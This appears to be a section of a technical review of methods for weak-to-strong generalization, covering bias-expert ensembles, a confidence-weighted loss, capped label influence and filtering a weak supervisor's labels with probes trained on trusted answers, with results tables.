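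Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023), in *Partition-and-Debias*, tried to correct image classifiers that may have picked up several unknown biases, without a list of those biases. They trained a network on images of digits with seven planted cues, such as the digit's colour, its position and the background texture. They then froze the network and tested how well a simple classifier could read each cue after each of its four blocks. Texture was easiest to read after the first block, while position and size were easiest after the last. A single bias detector at the end of the network would therefore miss some of these cues.

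The method runs two networks of the same size side by side, one meant to learn the task and the other the biases. Each block has an "expert" after it, with one classifier for the task and one for the biases. The bias classifiers train with the same bounded loss that Liu, Dong and Lei used to make a student ignore dubious labels. Here, the loss makes the classifiers concentrate on easy patterns.

The task classifiers are meant to give more weight to images that are hard for the bias classifiers, but the printed formula does the reverse, probably by mistake. A small gating network then mixes the four task predictions. Because the method uses reweighting rather than PoE, its effect could fade in a student that fits every label.

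With all seven cues present, each matching the digit 95% of the time, the full method raised accuracy from 53.9% with plain training to 70.4%. Experts attached only to the last block gave 52.1%, while experts at all four blocks gave 67.5% even without the example weights and the other debiasing parts. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the classifier use several depths of the network, and modelling the biases added only about 3 points. On face photographs with two biases, the method did no better than plain training.

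Li and colleagues say the method needs some training images that break the biases. A supervisor that always follows a bias supplies none, because its labels follow the bias even where the truth differs. The method also has trouble with complex errors, because its bias classifiers, like Mixed Capacity Ensembles, look for whatever is easy to learn. Growing the bias network along with the student would let it represent more, but it would then have to avoid learning the task. The experiments used one network size, so they don't show whether the loss alone can separate the bias from the task in a larger model.

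### Rewarding confident disagreement

Burns and colleagues tried a method that doesn't model the supervisor's errors at all. It assumes that a strong student often knows the right answer already, and it rewards the student for keeping its own answer. For a yes-or-no task, the loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability for yes, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy loss, and α is the weight on the student's answer. Minimizing this loss is the same as training the student towards a single target, (1 − α)·f_w + α·f̂. The table shows that target when the supervisor's probability for yes is 10%.

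| α | Target if the student currently answers yes | Target if the student currently answers no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 32.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 77.5% | 2.5% |

When α is below 0.5, training pulls the student towards the supervisor's answer. At 0.5 and above, the student can keep either answer. Burns and colleagues raised α from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes, which suits only tasks with evenly split answers. For other tasks, the share of yes answers would have to be estimated from the supervisor's labels, and a lenient supervisor would make that estimate too high.

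On the language datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, a student agreed with the true labels more often than with the labels it had trained on. Students also overfitted less. When the gap between the two models was large, using true labels instead of the supervisor's to decide when to stop training raised PGR by only about 5 points with the confidence loss, compared with about 15 without it.

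This is the clearest result against the claim that remedies must become less effective as students grow. The loss helped most when the student was much larger than the supervisor, and for small students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) offers some theoretical support, because in its analysis students with more decisive predictions gain more over their supervisors.

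The targets in the same table don't depend on which answer is true, so the loss can also preserve a student's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is 90% sure of the right answer and a large student is confident of the wrong one. The supervisor's label can then overturn the student's answer only in about the first 12% of training, before α reaches 0.44. After that, the loss holds the student near 77.5% for the wrong answer, unless training on other examples changes its answer. Burns and colleagues didn't test this case directly. Their results suggest that the students' confident disagreements were mostly right on these tasks, but that depends on the student knowing the task well. A student that has learned a popular myth from its pretraining data would keep it, whether or not the supervisor's labels repeat it.

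Other ways of keeping a student from copying its supervisor did worse in the same project. Stronger weight decay, dropout and the bounded loss brought no significant improvement. On the datasets the researchers tried, neither did training the student to answer rephrased questions consistently. The last result is a little surprising, because Lang and colleagues show that consistency between similar inputs is what lets a student correct its supervisor, but perhaps the students were already consistent enough.

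### Capping the influence of the labels

The LessWrong post that compared the student to a reader of a misprinted textbook proposes limiting how much the student can learn from the supervisor in total. The student would treat each label as a hint that, for example, doubles the odds of that label, rather than as a fact, as in ordinary Bayesian updating. On its own this only slows down imitation, since enough hints add up to certainty. The post therefore suggests making each new label count for less, so that the total stays below a fixed limit. If each label counts 0.1% less than the one before, all the labels together never count for more than 1,000 full-strength labels.

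Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the supervisor is 70% accurate, and that the student weighs three explanations of its labels. The explanation that the labels are coin flips starts out most plausible. The truth with random errors starts 100 bits behind it, and a detailed model of the supervisor that predicts 80% of its labels starts another 1,000 bits behind the truth. The truth overtakes the coin flips after about 840 labels, and the detailed model overtakes the truth after about 6,300, so a cap between those two numbers leaves the truth as the most plausible explanation.

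Now suppose a more capable student knows the supervisor well enough that the detailed model is only 100 bits behind the truth. The detailed model then overtakes the coin flips after about 720 labels, before the truth does, so no cap works. A cap protects against errors of any form that the student finds harder to learn than the task, but a student that knows its supervisor well may not find the supervisor's errors harder to learn.

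No experiments have tested the proposal. Its author calls the formal details rushed and assumes some way to measure a label's influence on a model, but doesn't specify one. The closest practical equivalents are a falling learning rate and stopping training early. Choosing the cap is hard for the same reason as choosing when to stop, because checking either choice requires true labels.

### Learning the errors from trusted labels

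A bias-only model has to be weak because it trains on the supervisor's labels, and a stronger model would learn the task from them as well as the errors. If trainers have trusted answers to some questions, they can instead train a model to predict whether the supervisor got each question wrong. This model can be as large as the data allow without simply relearning the task.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tested a version of this with small language models as supervisors. For each question with a known answer, they recorded the supervisor's internal state at the end of its answer and trained a small network to predict from that state whether the answer was right. They then had the supervisor label new questions, scored those labels with the network and trained the student only on the highest-scoring ones. For multiple-choice questions, the network learned from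 one dataset and scored labels on five others.

The table shows average accuracy on those five. The supervisor was the smallest model in each family, and its accuracy was 43.1% for OLMo2 and 52.6% for Qwen3. The "random" column shows accuracy after training on the same number of the supervisor's labels, chosen at random.

| Student | Random supervisor labels | Filtered supervisor labels | True labels | Gain from filtering |
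|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1B parameters | 49.0% | 50.5% | 49.6% | 1.5 |
| OLMo2, 7B | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 4.4 |
| OLMo2, 13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 59.2% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.8% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.2% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% | 1.1 |

The gain grew with student size in one model family and stayed small and roughly constant in the other. Filtered labels worked about as well as true ones at nearly every size. Selecting the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped much less (75.1% for the largest OLMo2 student), so the supervisor's internal state contained information about its mistakes that its confidence did not.

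Results on chess puzzles were more mixed. Qwen3 students trained on filtered labels roughly matched or beat those trained on true labels, but the OLMo2 students fell behind, and the gap widened with model size, from 0.3 points at 1B to 13 points at 13B.

Removing errors explained only part of the gains. On chess, the filter also favoured easier puzzles, which helped the smaller students. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the dataset's official answers, the students did slightly worse, partly because some of the supervisor's "wrong" moves were good.

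The filter needs trusted labels from a similar task. It worked when the network moved from one multiple-choice dataset to another, but it got worse when the task changed form, for example from multiple choice to chess. It also discards bad labels without replacing them, so if the supervisor is wrong about a whole kind of question, the student gets no usable labels for it and must rely on what it already knows. The filter can't read a human supervisor's internal state, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

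Trusted labels can also show how many errors get through. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest a cautious cutoff for the filter, based on a small trusted sample from the target task. If n of the sample's labels pass the cutoff and a share r of them are wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate is at most

r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 10% after observing 5%, trainers need about 600 trusted labels that pass the cutoff. In one example, about 16% of labels passed, so trainers would have to check about 3,700. Trainers who try many cutoffs and keep the best need a further correction. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) treats this as a budget problem. In one of its comparisons, a weak label costs a tenth as much as a good one, so 3,700 trusted labels would cost as much as 37,000 weak ones.

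### What each method needs to know

The methods differ most in whether the error has to be known or representable in advance, and in what happens as the student grows.

| Method | Must the error be known or representable in advance? | Effect of a larger student | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | Yes, the bias-only model must detect it | Probably harmful, but untested | Patterns the bias-only model can't see |
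| Several bias-only models | Not known, if the models find it themselves, but it must be easy to learn | Untested | Complex errors, and biases without exceptions |
| Confidence loss | No | Helps large students and slightly harms small ones | Mistakes the student is already confident of |
| Capped influence | No | Harmful if the student knows the supervisor better, by calculation only | Errors the student learns as easily as the task |
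| Filter trained on trusted labels | Not known, but the trusted questions must include similar errors | Gains level or growing on multiple choice, mixed on chess | Errors the trusted labels share, and kinds of question they don't cover |

Some of these methods could make up for each other's weaknesses. The confidence loss would preserve a myth that the student believes, but a filter trained on trusted labels could remove the labels in which the supervisor endorses it. The student would still need correct labels on that subject to unlearn the myth. For a preference such as length, a bias-only model is still easier to use because it can learn the pattern without trusted answers, although trainers would want some to check that they had not removed too much.
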